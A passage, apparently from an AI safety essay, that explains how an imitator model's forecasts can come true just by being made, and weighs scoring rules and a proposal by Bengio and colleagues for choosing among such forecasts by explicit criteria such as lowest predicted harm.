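Some people would make many different forecasts come true. Suppose someone with no settled preference between A and B picks A exactly as often as the imitator forecasts, for any forecast from 25 to 75 per cent. An imitator that always forecasts 75 per cent is accurate, and so is one that always forecasts 50 per cent. Over 1,000 choices, the person will pick A about 750 times with the first imitator and about 500 times with the second.

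The ordinary log score favours a forecast of 25 or 75 per cent, where the expected loss is 0.562 nats, compared with 0.693 at 50 per cent. Divergence scoring gives every forecast from 25 to 75 per cent the same score, because the divergence is zero throughout that range. Under zero-sum scoring, two imitators that give the same forecast in the range will tie. Consequence-invariant training can't reward any of these forecasts for its effects.

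The person's habits will still depend on the forecast, which may be set by chance. If the old records happen to show A 58 per cent of the time, an imitator that follows them will forecast 58 per cent. The person will then pick A 58 per cent of the time, so the next round of training will have no error to correct. The imitator thus keeps the person at 58 per cent, even though it has no incentive to do so.

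Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the releasing program and require it to use explicit, auditable criteria. Some of the criteria they allow can't settle the choice, because accuracy on past data doesn't depend on which forecast the program releases next, and forecasts that would each come true are equally consistent with their own effects. The program can also prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the earlier bank run example, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be accurate, the program would then select 10 per cent and probably save the bank.

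A harm estimate doesn't help if A and B are equally harmless. The program could release nothing, but an imitator that works with someone every day has to produce output that they will see. The developer could choose the forecast closest to how the person behaved before seeing any forecasts, but would then again need to estimate how the person would behave without influence. The developer could also describe the possible habits to the person and let them choose, provided the imitator has no part in how the options are presented.
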